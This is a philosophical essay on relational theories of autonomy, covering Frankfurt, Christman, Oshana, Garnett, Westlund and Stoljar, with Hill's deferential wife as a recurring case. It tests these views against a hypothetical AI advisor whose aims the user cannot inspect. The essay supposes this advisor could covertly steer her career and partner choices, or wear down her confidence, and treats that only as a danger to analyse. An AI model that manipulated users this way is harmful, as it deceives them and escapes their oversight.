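# Relational autonomy and dependence on AI advisors

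## What relational theories of autonomy claim

Relational autonomy is a family of views in moral and political philosophy on which a person's relations to other people help cause her autonomy or are part of what autonomy is. A person is autonomous, or self-governing, when she acts on motives, reasons and values that are her own. The word "autonomy" joins the Greek for "self" and "rule", and it first described city states that governed themselves, as Lee (2023) recounts in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*. Feminist philosophers developed the relational views, largely to explain how subordination damages women's self-government. The views also bear on a newer kind of dependence, in which a person regularly consults an AI system, here called an AI advisor, about what to believe, want or do.

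Suppose one such user consults an AI advisor most days about her work, her money and her love life. The advisor aims at her good and answers her honestly. It also knows her so well that, by choosing which facts to mention and when, it could lead her over some months to want a different career or partner without noticing the influence. Neither she nor anyone acting for her can see what it is aiming at or contest what it does. So far, though, it has only answered her questions. When she asked about a job in another city, it gave her the salary after tax and the local rents. She thought it over and turned the job down because she wanted to live near her sister. Is that wish her own?

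The advisor's power over her is uncontrolled, in the sense that the people subject to it cannot effectively check or contest it. (Older texts say "arbitrary".) The advisor may work exactly as designed, and its maker may be able to switch it off quickly, but its power is still uncontrolled because her wishes are at stake and she has no check on it. A faulty advisor would count as controlled if she could inspect, overrule and replace it. Republican political philosophers call exposure to uncontrolled power domination, whether or not anyone uses the power.

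### Endorsement on reflection

Philosophers usually set two kinds of conditions for self-government. Catriona Mackenzie, in a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), describes them as competence conditions, the abilities a person needs to act effectively on her motives, and authenticity conditions, which specify what makes those motives her own. Theories differ over how to test whether a preference is authentic. The user is clearly competent, since she understands what she reads, weighs it and acts on her conclusions.

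The most influential tests of authenticity come from procedural accounts, which hold that a preference is autonomous if it passes, or could pass, the right kind of inner reflection, whatever its content. These accounts have dominated the debate since the 1970s, when Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed theories that rank a person's desires in levels. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as to smoke or to move house, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt's theory centers on second-order volitions, which are a person's wishes that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves her to act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, a person acts autonomously on this model if a second-order volition endorses the desire behind her action, regardless of where that volition came from.

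Frankfurt illustrates the test with an unwilling addict, who wants the drug and takes it but wishes that this desire did not move him, so he does not have the will he wants. The user, by contrast, wants to stay near her sister, acts on that desire, and on reflection is glad that it moves her. Her endorsement is also wholehearted, as Frankfurt required.

Frankfurt complicates this result in a passage reproduced in Pomona College's teaching notes. He wrote that a person can feel the lack of free will even when his will and his second-order volitions agree, if he is aware that the agreement is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". The parallel with the user's case is weak, because she brought her wishes into line with her deeper commitments herself, by thinking. Someone might say that they match only because the advisor didn't interfere, but its restraint was at most a condition of her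 being able to do this.

Critics soon found gaps in the hierarchical model. Gary Watson pointed out that if a first-order desire needs a higher-order one to endorse it, the higher-order desire seems to need endorsement too, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that the series stops, without arbitrariness, at a commitment the person makes without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate about further. The other standard objection, about manipulation, matters more for the user. If a hypnotist implants both a desire and the second-order volition that endorses it, the victim passes Frankfurt's test as well as anyone. The user would also pass if her advisor manipulated her higher-order wishes along with her other desires. Because the test gives the same result before and after such manipulation, it is a poor way to detect it.

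Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, held that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her, and that this identification must itself meet procedural constraints. Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999) sets out the two conditions as authenticity, which is identification after critical reflection, and procedural independence, which excludes influences that make the identification "in some way alien to the individual". John Christman went further by making the desire's history part of the test. In his later formulation, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, a desire is authentic if critical reflection on how it came about would not alienate the person from it. By alienation he means judging the desire negatively or having a negative emotional reaction to it.

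The hypnotist's victim fails Dworkin's test, and also fails Christman's if learning how she acquired the desire would make her reject it. The user passes both, because her wish to live near her sister came from their childhood and some figures about rent, and she would not reject it on learning that. The advisor's unused power played no part in forming the wish, so she would pass any test based only on her mind and what has happened to it.

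### Why feminist philosophers wanted more

Early feminist writers distrusted autonomy altogether. They associated it with the self-made man, who owes no one anything, and with a picture of persons as social atoms. That ideal would count a life spent caring for others as falling short. Later writers kept the concept but changed its picture of the person. In Veltman and Piper's collection, Mackenzie lists three claims they share. A theory of autonomy has to fit people who are vulnerable and depend on one another, allow that social practices and history shape people's identities, and treat social conditions that restrict self-determination as unjust. She adds that the theory is still about individuals, whose freedom and welfare limit what groups may claim from them.

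None of this refutes a procedural account, since a person can reflect on her attachments and endorse them. Cases of oppression posed a harder problem. Paul Benson described an eighteen-year-old college student who does well and has many friends, yet regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. She has absorbed the idea that her looks measure her worth, and if she reflects on her beauty treatments, she judges them by that idea and endorses them. Benson used the case against Christman's earlier historical test, on which a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. The student has absorbed the norm so deeply that she probably would not have resisted it even if she had noticed it developing.

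Jon Elster makes a similar point with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that he did not want them. Elster called this adaptive preference formation, and took it to be an unconscious process that spares the fox the discomfort of wanting what he cannot have. Martha Nussbaum found something like it among poor working women in India. One of them, Vasanti, thought her husband's violence was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot.

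A different complaint concerns the woman's position rather than her psychology. Even if she reflects flawlessly, she may have so few real options, or be so subject to someone else's command, that it seems wrong to say she governs herself. Only this complaint applies to the user. Benson's student has a damaged standard of judgment, and Vasanti may have lowered her hopes to fit her circumstances, but by stipulation nothing like this has happened to the user. If the user's autonomy falls short, it is because of her position.

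Procedural theorists can reply that their test is neutral about content, so a theorist cannot use it to declare other women's choices defective merely because she dislikes them. Uma Narayan wrote about the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know that the practice limits their education and mobility, but they also value the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Narayan objected to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy" and proposed a very low standard, under which a choice is autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion. The user easily meets this standard, as does nearly everyone else. Most feminist theorists think it too low for that reason, since oppression seldom works through impairment or open force.

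### Mackenzie and Stoljar's classification

Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar sorted the replies to these cases in the introduction to their 2000 collection *Relational Autonomy*, and writers on the subject still use their scheme. It distinguishes theories that give social relations a causal role in autonomy from those that give them a constitutive role. It separately classifies theories as procedural, weakly substantive or strongly substantive, depending on how far they build values into autonomy.

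| Type of theory | Its claim | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Causally relational | Relations produce or damage autonomy | Parents and teachers give a child the skills of reflection, and an oppressive upbringing stunts them |
| Constitutively relational | Relations are part of the definition of autonomy | A slave lacks autonomy however clearly he thinks, because another person has power over his life |
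| Procedural | The right kind of reflection is enough, whatever the preference | A woman who stays in an abusive marriage because of religious norms she really cares about can be autonomous |
| Weakly substantive | Autonomy requires certain attitudes to oneself, but no particular preferences | A person without self-respect lacks autonomy, whatever she chooses |
| Strongly substantive | Some preferences cannot be autonomous because of their content | Nobody can autonomously prefer to be a slave |

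Marilyn Friedman, who gave the marriage example, holds that the wife's choice passes the threshold for autonomy, but that the wife is less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

Each theory can be classified by both distinctions. Procedural theories are usually causally relational: bad relations can weaken a person's powers of reflection, but if those powers survive intact, so does her autonomy. There are exceptions, such as Andrea Westlund's view, which is neutral about content but constitutively relational. Weakly substantive theories can also be causal, because contempt from others wears down self-respect but is not the same thing as its loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's feminist entry classifies strongly substantive theories as constitutive because they make external conditions necessary for autonomy. That seems too quick, since a theory can limit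 what an autonomous person may want without limiting what relations she may have with others. A free woman who longs to be somebody's slave has a preference that such a theory forbids, yet nobody has any power over her.

The difference matters for the user. She wants a decent job and a flat near her sister. These wishes are not servile, and no limit on content excludes them. As far as the case goes, she does not lack self-respect either. A causal theorist can say that she is at risk, because she might begin to shape her questions to suit the advisor or stop practising the judgment that it readily supplies. Those would be real losses, but they are predictions, and the case stipulates that nothing like this has happened yet. She can count as less than autonomous today only under a constitutive theory that includes a condition about power.

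Theorists have since made the distinction in other terms. In *Relational autonomy*, Mackenzie describes a debate between internalists, who think autonomy depends only on a person's psychology, and externalists, who think it also depends on her circumstances. The user is a hard case for internalists because they have to say that the advisor's power over her doesn't affect her autonomy until it affects her mind.

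### A person's autonomy and a preference's

Some constitutive theorists define global autonomy, the autonomy of a person or a life over time. Marina Oshana's account, for example, requires actual power and authority over the main affairs of one's life. Others define local autonomy, the autonomy of one choice or preference at one time. For Susan Brison, a choice's autonomy depends on whether the chooser had a wide enough range of significant options when she made it.

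A person can have global autonomy but lack local autonomy, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the example of an addicted smoker, who may run her life as she sees fit but be unable to govern her smoking. Mackenzie describes a patient whose addiction seriously impairs his autonomy over his life as a whole, but who can still decide autonomously whether to accept a particular treatment. She also recognises an intermediate level, programmatic autonomy, which applies to whole areas of life. For example, a woman may be autonomous at work but controlled by someone else at home.

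Authenticity is narrower than local autonomy. Suppose a prisoner has loved chess since boyhood and now plays it all day because the prison offers nothing else. On Brison's account, his choice to play is not autonomous, because he has no significant alternative. His love of chess is still authentic, because it did not come from his imprisonment.

Whether the user is autonomous is therefore a separate question from whether her wish to live near her sister is authentic. Her autonomy depends on her standing over time, which may well be defective if an advisor could remake her wishes at any moment, while authenticity is a question about the particular wish. Someone who concludes that she is not autonomous needs a further argument to show that the wish is inauthentic.

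Keeping the questions apart matters because autonomy normally protects a person from paternalism, in which others override her will for her own good. If the advisor's power alone made her wishes inauthentic, anyone who wanted to overrule her decision about the job could say that it was never really hers. Even the advisor's maker could say this, citing a power that the maker itself had created.

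## The deferential wife and autonomy as social standing

Much of the debate over whether social position alone can deprive a person of autonomy concerns the deferential wife, a character the American philosopher Thomas Hill invented in *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to entertain and has sex whenever he is in the mood. When he finds a better job in another city, she moves willingly, giving almost no weight to her friends or her own preferences about where to live. He doesn't defer to her in other matters in return. Hill writes that she "tends not to form her own interests, values, and ideals", and that when she does form some she ranks them below her husband's. She is happy and takes pride in serving him.

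Many readers feel that such a woman does not govern herself, but it is hard to say why once the easy explanations are ruled out. Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* stipulates that nobody threatens the wife, that she does not fear a ruinous divorce, and that deference is not merely the best of her bad options. Garnett admits that this is unrealistic, because most women who enter unequal marriages are probably making the best of poor options. He compares them to someone who hands her purse to a mugger, whose problem lies in her circumstances rather than her values. Hill's wife would defer even without such outside pressure.

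### Why she can pass a procedural test

When the wife agrees to move, a procedural theorist asks whether she is competent. Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women’s Autonomy*, describes the usual standard as minimal rationality and freedom from delusion, paranoia and self-deception. The wife knows her friends will be far away and she will miss them. She understands what her husband wants and what she will lose by moving.

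The deferential wife wants to do what her husband wants, and she wants that desire to move her, so she has the second-order volition that Frankfurt requires. She has no reservations and sees no reason to deliberate further. The philosopher Andrea Westlund, who has written about the case at length, finds her remarkable partly because she seems so unambivalent about serving.

Christman would also ask how the desire arose. Suppose the wife realizes that her mother and her church taught her to serve. If she is grateful to them, the discovery does not alienate her from the desire. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann 2008) describes two safeguards that Christman adds. Her reaction must stay the same across a variety of circumstances, and her upbringing must not have disabled the abilities she uses to reflect. To check her upbringing, Christman asks whether she could realistically imagine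 choosing otherwise if she sincerely came to value the alternative. A woman whose family kept her out of school, punished her curiosity and trained her for a single role would probably fail. But if the wife has a degree and a sister who runs a business, and can picture her sister's life but doesn't want it, she passes.

One objection is that a person with hardly any values of her own has nothing to judge her desires by. Susan Babbitt argues similarly that habitual servility defines the wife's sense of self, and that the concept of autonomy does not apply to such a self. But the wife does have one ideal, being a good wife, and she holds it firmly enough to judge her other desires by it. A monk or a single-minded athlete may also have few values beyond a single ideal.

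Garnett thinks that anyone who equates self-government with government by an authentic self will have to accept that the deferential wife can be self-governing. Modern theories locate the authentic self in some structure among a person's actual desires, beliefs and values. Human psychology is so malleable that a desire with almost any content could occupy the right place in that structure, so the wife's deference may be a fundamental part of her authentic self. She may have learned it as other people learn honesty or thrift. She may be unable to give a further reason for it, but the same is true of anyone's most basic values.

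According to Martin, procedural theorists treat social conditions as causes that help or hinder reflection, so they look for outside pressures such as punishment, another person's control or a lack of opportunities. They therefore miss the ideal of the good wife, which supplies the terms in which the wife understands herself rather than pressing on her from outside. It is hard to explain the harm this ideal does without criticising the view of women it contains.

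Hill himself criticises the wife's deference because he thinks she fails to respect herself as her husband's moral equal, and he may well be right. But Garnett replies that a country can govern itself badly without anyone else governing it, and sees no reason why a person should be different. A critic who condemns the wife's values still has to explain why someone who lives by bad values is not governing herself.

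### Oshana's answer

In *Personal Autonomy and Society*, Marina Oshana (1998) rejected "internalist" theories, which consider only a person's psychology. She argued that a person is autonomous only if certain relations hold between her and the people around her. Oshana (2006), in *Personal Autonomy in Society*, developed this into a full social-relational account, on which autonomy is actual power and authority over the matters central to one's life, including the choice of a partner, whether to start a family, and the pursuit of a career. On her view the wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient".

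In several examples, Oshana distinguishes being subservient from wanting to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's feminist entry describes three, including one about a serf whose feudal lord protects him and controls the routine business of his life. Oshana holds that the serf lacks autonomy, however content he may be, because the lord has that control.

In Oshana's example, "Taliban Woman" has embraced a life of extreme dependence out of religious piety. She may not earn her own living. Her children's father has legal custody of them, and his male relatives would get custody if he died. She has no say in how long her daughters go to school, and she can travel only with permission and a male relative. Any show of independence would bring swift and harsh punishment. Oshana denies that the woman is autonomous, because her plan of life continues only as long as other people will it.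 Oshana does not question her piety or her powers of reflection.

The freed prisoner is the reverse case. He has the mental competence that autonomy requires, but he would rather go back to prison. Oshana still counts him as autonomous once he is outside. He may have had the same wish the day before his release, when he was not autonomous, so the wish cannot explain the difference. Garnett mentions a similar case from Oshana's book, the "Would-be Surrendered Woman", who has substantial control over her life but wishes she didn't. Oshana counts her as autonomous too.

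These verdicts let Oshana avoid the difficulty that Garnett raises for Hill. She has to show only that someone else is running the pious woman's life, not that the woman's values are mistaken or that mistaken values are incompatible with self-government. In a chapter of Veltman and Piper's collection, she says that an autonomous person can value subordinate roles, unless that person has absorbed oppressive norms so thoroughly that she can no longer exercise effective practical control. Critics accuse Oshana of paternalism and of disrespect towards women who endorse their situation, but they can't fairly accuse her of judging women's desires.

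### The seven conditions

Oshana's definition is short, but her book lists seven conditions that an autonomous person must meet. Some concern the person's mind and others the person's social standing.

- Self-knowledge: she is capable of being aware of herself, understanding herself and evaluating herself.
- Rationality: she can find means to her ends, and can think critically about the ends.
- Procedural independence: her motives did not come from influences that bypassed or subverted her powers of reflection.
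- Self-respect: she regards herself as competent and worthy to direct her own life.
- Control: she can manage the key parts of her life even against people or institutions that might try to take them over.
- Adequate options: she has a real range of things to choose from, including at least one that does not amount to giving up her autonomy. Her own satisfaction with the range does not make it adequate.
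- Substantive independence: her social position makes her immune to arbitrary interference by others.

Baumann stresses that Oshana's condition of regulative control goes far beyond psychology. A person has such control only if her social position lets her stay in charge of her affairs when others might try to control them. Taliban Woman may know herself well and reason flawlessly, but she could not keep her children or leave town if her male relatives objected.

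In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett complains that Oshana justifies having exactly these seven requirements mainly by appealing to intuitions about her case studies. Garnett finds the resulting list attractive, but thinks this approach leaves Oshana with no principled way to settle a dispute when people's intuitions differ.

The complaint seems too harsh about most of the list. If autonomy is power and authority over one's life, it is fairly clear why a person needs self-knowledge and reason to use that power, and why she would have trouble exercising authority she thought herself unfit for. If someone else had secretly installed her aims, her power would serve that person. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, Oshana reduces the account to three elements: the ability to oversee the decisions and relationships central to one's life, the warrant to do so, and the power to act on that ability.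 All seven conditions fit under these elements.

But the definition combines two separate concerns: whether a person can direct her own life, and whether she is at the mercy of other people. Joseph Raz, whose work on autonomy also includes a condition about options, imagines a woman alone on a desert island whom a wild animal hunts day and night. She can do almost nothing except try to stay alive, so she has very little power over the direction of her life, but nobody rules her. She lacks autonomy if it means directing one's own life, but if it means not being ruled by other people, she is autonomous and badly short of freedom, which is how Garnett would describe a person with few options. Garnett's own remedy for Oshana's list is to make resistance to other people's wills the single requirement. Oshana's condition about options belongs with the first concern, while substantive independence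 belongs with the second. An illness can upset a person's plans as thoroughly as a landlord can, but it doesn't interfere with her arbitrarily in Oshana's sense. Garnett is therefore right that Oshana needs a further reason for including both conditions.

She also needs to say how much dependence is too much, since everyone depends on employers, banks and relatives. Here she offers more than intuition. Her chapter discusses hotel maids, waitresses and nursing home aides, who do hard work for low pay and can easily lose their jobs. To tell a real threat to autonomy from ordinary insecurity, she asks which areas of a person's life are at risk, how much effort it would take to challenge the insecurity, and what the person would have to give up to do so. A worker who is one pay cheque from homelessness has a great deal at risk and can hardly defy her employer, whereas a tenured professor can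 argue with hers.

### Choosing to defer

Hill's wife is a harder case for Oshana than Taliban Woman is. Suppose the wife lives under fair laws and has savings and a profession. Suppose also that her husband could not stop her from refusing to move, and would not try. She then seems to have all the powers the freed prisoner has, and she uses them to do what her husband wants. Oshana blames the wife's personal relations and the institutions of her society, and most real marriages of this kind would give Oshana ample grounds for doing so. If the marriage leaves the wife without money or a legal claim to her home, she lacks control and substantive independence. But in the version Garnett stipulates, the husband may have no such power, and it is unclear what, apart from her own attitudes, makes her subservient.

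Garnett concludes that those attitudes themselves put her under her husband's rule. He defines practical deference as a disposition to treat the fact that another person wants something, whatever it is, as an especially weighty reason to bring it about. When the wife draws up a guest list, she invites people because her husband wants them there, not because he has helped her see that they are good company. She would have invited different people for the same reason. She obeys as if under threat, although nobody is threatening her. A robber's threat similarly gives the victim a strong reason to hand over her money, and would have given her an equally strong reason to hand over her ring or stand on one leg if he had demanded that instead.

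This explains why her autonomy suffers without appealing to her true self, because Garnett asks only whether she is free from other people's rule. But his account needs to separate deference from love, or it would imply that every devoted parent's autonomy suffers too. He imagines a woman who finds her elderly father's company difficult but takes him into her home. She is obeying him if she does it simply because he wants it, and caring for him if she does it because she thinks it best for him. If she learned that he would be better off in a care home, a caring daughter would refuse his wish, while an obedient one would still grant it.

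Garnett also thinks that Hill's description is ambiguous on this point. A wife who puts her husband's good far above her own, but refuses to support his smoking, is devoted to him but does not defer to his will. If he takes her devotion and gives none back, the marriage is unjust, but Garnett does not think she has lost any autonomy. Other women only seem to defer. Garnett describes one who has always wanted a grand house, designer clothes and a traditional marriage, and has carefully chosen a husband who wants the same. If he suggested moving to a beach hut in Bermuda, she would look for another husband.

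As for the wife who really does defer, Garnett accepts the procedural theorist's verdict on her choice of marriage. She chose it freely and for reasons she accepts, so that choice can be fully autonomous. The life she has chosen is still less autonomous than it might have been. He compares her to a woman who has always dreamed of serving in the army. She enlists freely in wartime, and then has to obey orders and can't leave her post, because deserters are shot. She is living the life she wanted, and that life gives her little say over what she does. Garnett follows the political philosopher Clare Chambers in calling the soldier's control over her choice of life second-order autonomy, and her missing control within that life first-order autonomy. (Frankfurt's orders of desire are a different matter.)

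One weakness of the comparison is that the soldier has given up the power to leave, while the wife could set her husband's wishes aside whenever she liked. Garnett accepts this, and holds that she retains second-order autonomy because her deference is under her voluntary control. But if her husband's authority lasts only as long as she grants it, it is questionable whether he really rules her. Garnett's answer is most convincing when he compares living a life to writing a novel. A novelist who decides to follow someone else's plot has the final say over the book, but she is less fully its author than if she had devised the plot herself. Similarly, a young man who gives up architecture to run the family farm, because he thinks a son should do as his father wishes, has made his own decision but is living a partly "ghost-written" life rather than one of his own design.

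For Oshana, the wife's loss therefore requires someone to have power over her, while for Garnett it requires only her willingness to obey. They also disagree about people who want a master but don't have one. Oshana calls the freed prisoner autonomous without reservation. But if he misses having others direct him, Garnett's argument implies that he is not fully the author of his life, because he has to make his own way against his will. Garnett concludes that a person who wants to live under another's will loses some self-authorship whether or not she gets what she wants.

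### The advisor's user under Oshana's conditions

The user of the AI advisor is in almost the opposite position to the wife Garnett describes. That wife defers to a man who may have no power over her. The advisor has a great deal of power over the user, but she does not defer to it. She took its figures for salary and rent as information and decided for herself.

Garnett distinguishes relying on someone's judgment from deferring to their will. A patient who takes the medicine her doctor recommends relies on the doctor's judgment of what is good for her, not on what the doctor wants. If she discovered that the doctor had a grudge and was recommending a harmful drug, she would instead take whatever the doctor privately judged best. The user relies on her advisor in a similar way. If it told her that it would like her to move, she would have no additional reason to go. She therefore has no disposition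 of practical deference. Garnett adds that relying on another's judgment can also undermine autonomy, but he leaves the question of when it does so to theories of testimony.

Another user might fail his test without knowing it. Garnett describes hidden deference, in which a person always has good reasons ready for doing what someone else wants, and may even have got them from that person, but isn't moved by them. A user would show the signs he lists if she found a new argument for every course her advisor seemed to favour, and didn't change her mind when friends showed what was wrong with the arguments. By contrast, the user who turned down the job acted out of attachment to her sister, which didn't come from the advisor.

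Oshana's conditions give a less comfortable result. The table shows whether she meets each condition while the advisor does not use its power, and what would make her fail it.

| Condition | While the power is unused | What would make her fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | She meets it | The advisor gives her a false picture of herself |
| Rationality | She meets it | She loses the ability to weigh reasons without help |
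| Procedural independence | She meets it | The advisor produces a desire in her by steering what she sees |
| Self-respect | She meets it | She comes to think herself unfit to decide |
| Control | She fails it, if hidden steering counts as control | The advisor's power is enough |
| Adequate options | She meets it | Her real choices disappear, or the advisor hides them from her |
| Substantive independence | She fails it | The advisor's power is enough |

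The conditions she meets concern her mind, her past and the choices in front of her. The advisor has not damaged any of these, though there is a risk that it could. Paul Benson used the film *Gaslight* (1944), in which a husband makes his wife believe that she is forgetting things and losing her mind, to show why autonomy requires a sense of one's own worth. An advisor that knew a user well could wear down her confidence by similar means, and she would then lose her self-respect in Oshana's sense.

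The control condition is harder to apply. Oshana describes control as the ability to hold out against people or institutions that might attempt coercive control. The advisor could steer the user without coercing her, so on a literal reading she meets the condition. That seems too generous, because the condition is meant to ensure that she can keep control of her affairs if someone else tries to take over. Influence she can't notice would take that control from her more surely than a threat, which she could at least recognise and resent.

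She can stop consulting the advisor whenever she likes, so she has more control over it than Taliban Woman has over her male relatives. But being able to leave protects people mainly from treatment they can see. If the advisor began to steer her, everything would look normal, so she would have no particular reason to leave.

She more clearly fails the condition of substantive independence, which requires immunity to arbitrary interference. She has no check on the advisor, so she is not immune even though the advisor has been honest so far. In the chapter for Veltman and Piper, Oshana also says that, whatever a person's own preferences, the control required for autonomy rests partly on an external authority that rules out domination.

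Oshana's test for threatening kinds of dependence mostly supports the same conclusion. The areas at risk are the user's career and her choice of partner, both of which Oshana names as significant. To challenge the advisor's influence, the user would first have to detect it, perhaps by checking months of advice against other sources. Only the question about the burden on the person supports counting her as autonomous, because she isn't struggling and has lost nothing so far. But that question tells us less about someone who is unaware that there is anything to resist than about people like the hotel maid, who know that they are insecure and wear themselves out resisting it. Oshana's remark about financial insecurity fits the user better. She says that a person's autonomy is diminished if she cannot challenge "potential encroachments" by those with power over her, so no encroachment need have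 taken place.

Oshana's examples give weaker support than her conditions do for denying that the user is autonomous. The lord runs the serf's affairs, Taliban Woman's relatives decide when she may travel, and the deferential wife's husband gets his way every day. In each case someone else's will is already shaping the person's life. One could accept everything Oshana says about these people and still hold that the user is autonomous, since she and nobody else is managing her life. But she manages it only for as long as the advisor lets her, so the two concerns within Oshana's definition give different answers. If autonomy is only about managing one's own life, the user's autonomy is in danger but she has not yet lost any of it. Oshana cannot say this while she keeps substantive independence as a separate requirement.

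Because Oshana's conditions define global autonomy, the user can fail them and still have an authentic wish to live near her sister, just as a serf may love his village for reasons entirely his own. On Oshana's view, the user, like the prisoner, needs a change in her circumstances to become autonomous, such as the means to find out what the advisor is aiming at and to overrule or replace it. Neither further reflection nor another year of honest answers from the advisor would make her autonomous.

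## The woman who chooses submission and can defend it

Oshana argues that Taliban Woman is not autonomous, because other people have power over her, whatever she thinks of it. Andrea Westlund challenged that verdict in 2009 by imagining two fundamentalist women who both freely accept a life of subordination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only one of the women is prepared to consider and respond to other people's criticisms, even if the criticisms don't convince her.

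Suppose a cousin asks each woman why her daughters should leave school at twelve. The first replies that her husband has decided it, and answers every further question the same way. The second explains what she thinks a girl's education is for and admits that the cousin has a point about widows who cannot read, but still takes her daughters out of school. Westlund holds that only the second woman governs herself.

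### Answerability

Westlund's condition for autonomy is a disposition "to hold oneself answerable to external critical perspectives" on the commitments that guide one's actions. This disposition is different from skill in argument. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund (2011) grants that a deeply deferential woman may be able to examine objections and construct arguments, but says the woman does not expect this of herself. She hears each challenge as addressed through her to someone else. If a friend asks Hill's deferential wife why the couple must move, the wife treats it as a question for her husband, much as a receptionist takes a message.

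The test is meant to be neutral about what a person values, so that a woman can pass it while believing that wives should obey. Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, doubts that it is wholly neutral, because holding oneself answerable already means applying a standard to oneself, and people disagree about when anyone owes an answer. Westlund replies that a person need not believe in answerability to have it. A woman may bristle at the idea that she owes anyone an explanation and still pass the test, as long as she holds herself answerable for that view too.

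James Rocha, another contributor to the symposium, objected that the test counts too many people as autonomous. His example was Clayton Bigsby, a blind white supremacist in a Dave Chappelle sketch who does not know that he is black. Bigsby has written scores of books defending his views, so Rocha thought that Westlund would have to call him autonomous. She denies this, because Bigsby cannot entertain the possibility that he is wrong. She thinks being answerable involves some humility, meaning openness to finding that one cannot defend a commitment.

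Westlund counts a woman in a closed community as autonomous if she would respond to a serious critic, even if she never meets one. Most people have some values that no one has ever questioned, and it would be odd to say that they are not autonomous in holding them. But the test is hard to apply because it depends on what someone would do in conversations that may never take place.

### The women of the Egyptian mosque movement

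In *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*, Ranjoo Seodu Herr distrusts invented examples like Taliban Woman. Herr points out that most Afghan women resisted the Taliban's rules, and turns instead to the women's mosque movement in Egypt, which the anthropologist Saba Mahmood described in *Politics of Piety*. Its members teach one another the Quran and correct Islamic conduct. Through the movement, Egyptian women held public meetings in mosques for the first time. However, they teach only other women, and leave sermons and leading prayers to men. They also train themselves in modesty, uncomplaining endurance and fear of God.

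Mahmood found contentious exchanges quite common among these women. In one set of lessons at a conservative Cairo mosque, students between fifteen and twenty-two disputed with their teachers over how far unrelated men and women may mix, and the teachers did not try to shut the discussion down. They debated how to apply the rules, but everyone involved took for granted that God had ordained female modesty and that women's appearance threatened the community.

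Westlund requires the women to answer only legitimate challenges to the rules. A challenge is legitimate only if the critic has a relationship to them in which it makes sense for her to ask, such as being a relative, neighbour or fellow citizen, and if the kind of answer she expects suits the context. The women could therefore dismiss a foreign feminist's questions as impertinent and still be answerable.

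Herr nevertheless concludes that the Egyptian women fail the test. She relies on another of Westlund's characters, the Anti-Feminist, who defers to her husband because of a religious or secular creed. The Anti-Feminist is autonomous if she is willing to answer further challenges to the creed, but not if her only answer is that the Bible tells her to defer. Herr expects the Egyptian women to give that kind of answer when a critic asks why they always obey God. They also try to make obedience automatic, so that they do the right thing without having to think.

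This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. In the Cairo debates, women answer for how they live, but Herr is guessing how they would respond to a question about obedience itself. Their pursuit of automatic obedience does not show how they would respond either. Herr, following Mahmood, compares the women to a concert pianist who submits to a painful discipline to master her instrument. The pianist does not think about each finger, but she may well be able to say why she practises and to consider whether she should stop.

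Herr thinks the women's failure shows that self-government is a modern Western ideal, and she does not think less of them for it. She proposes judging people's agency by their capacity to tell right from wrong and live accordingly. That may be a better basis for respect, but we can't use it to determine who is running a person's life, since someone can have a good moral sense and no say in where she lives.

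### Stoljar's feminist intuition

Others think Westlund's test is too easy to pass. Natalie Stoljar's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia returns to Benson's student who measures her worth by her looks. The student may be ready to explain her beauty treatments, because she thinks the fashion industry's standards are the right ones to apply to her. People who have embraced an oppressive norm often defend it with confidence. In *Answerability*, Stoljar (2018) argues that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. On this view, it may be fair to blame the second devout woman for taking her daughters out of school, since she can answer for it, even if she does not govern her own life.

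Stoljar's own position starts from what she called, in 2000, the feminist intuition that preferences shaped by oppressive norms are not autonomous. Daventry (2020) explains in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* that, on this view, the wife in Hill's example lacks autonomy insofar as she acts on the false idea that a woman's worth depends on pleasing men. Stoljar turned the intuition into a requirement that an autonomous person be competent to criticise false and oppressive norms and keep them out of her decisions.

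Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, illustrates the requirement with Jane, a contented housewife who has no interest in questioning traditional ideas about women's work. Stoljar objects to how Jane's preference for domestic life was formed, so she would deny that it is autonomous even if Jane had savings, a profession and a husband with no power over her. Oshana looks at Jane's circumstances instead, and could call her autonomous if they were good enough. The two also disagree about a woman under the Taliban who despises its rules and obeys only to avoid a beating. No oppressive norm has shaped what she wants, so by the feminist intuition, nothing is wrong with her preferences, but Oshana would say she lacks autonomy.

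Stoljar later moved closer to Oshana. According to Khader's *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), Stoljar argued in 2014 that autonomous people need the "freedom to do otherwise" than follow oppressive norms, meaning they can break those norms without loss. This condition concerns a woman's surroundings, so Jane could meet it without changing what she wants.

Marilyn Friedman offers a rival to the original intuition. She thinks it equally feminist to recognise that women in traditional roles often live by values worth caring about, and not slavishly. Jane would agree, and would resent being told that her wishes are a symptom of oppression. Lee thinks that anyone who doubts Jane's autonomy should at least ask for her reasons first, because outsiders easily mistake what other people want and why. But Lee also warns that such conversations can favour articulate people and hide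 oppressive influences. A woman may explain herself badly even though she has thought hard about her life, or explain herself well by repeating what she has heard since childhood.

Stoljar asks where a preference came from, so her question is closer than Oshana's to whether the preference is the person's own. If the user of the AI advisor chose to stay near her sister because she was brought up to think that women should not leave their families for a career, Stoljar would doubt that her choice was autonomous, for reasons that have nothing to do with the advisor.

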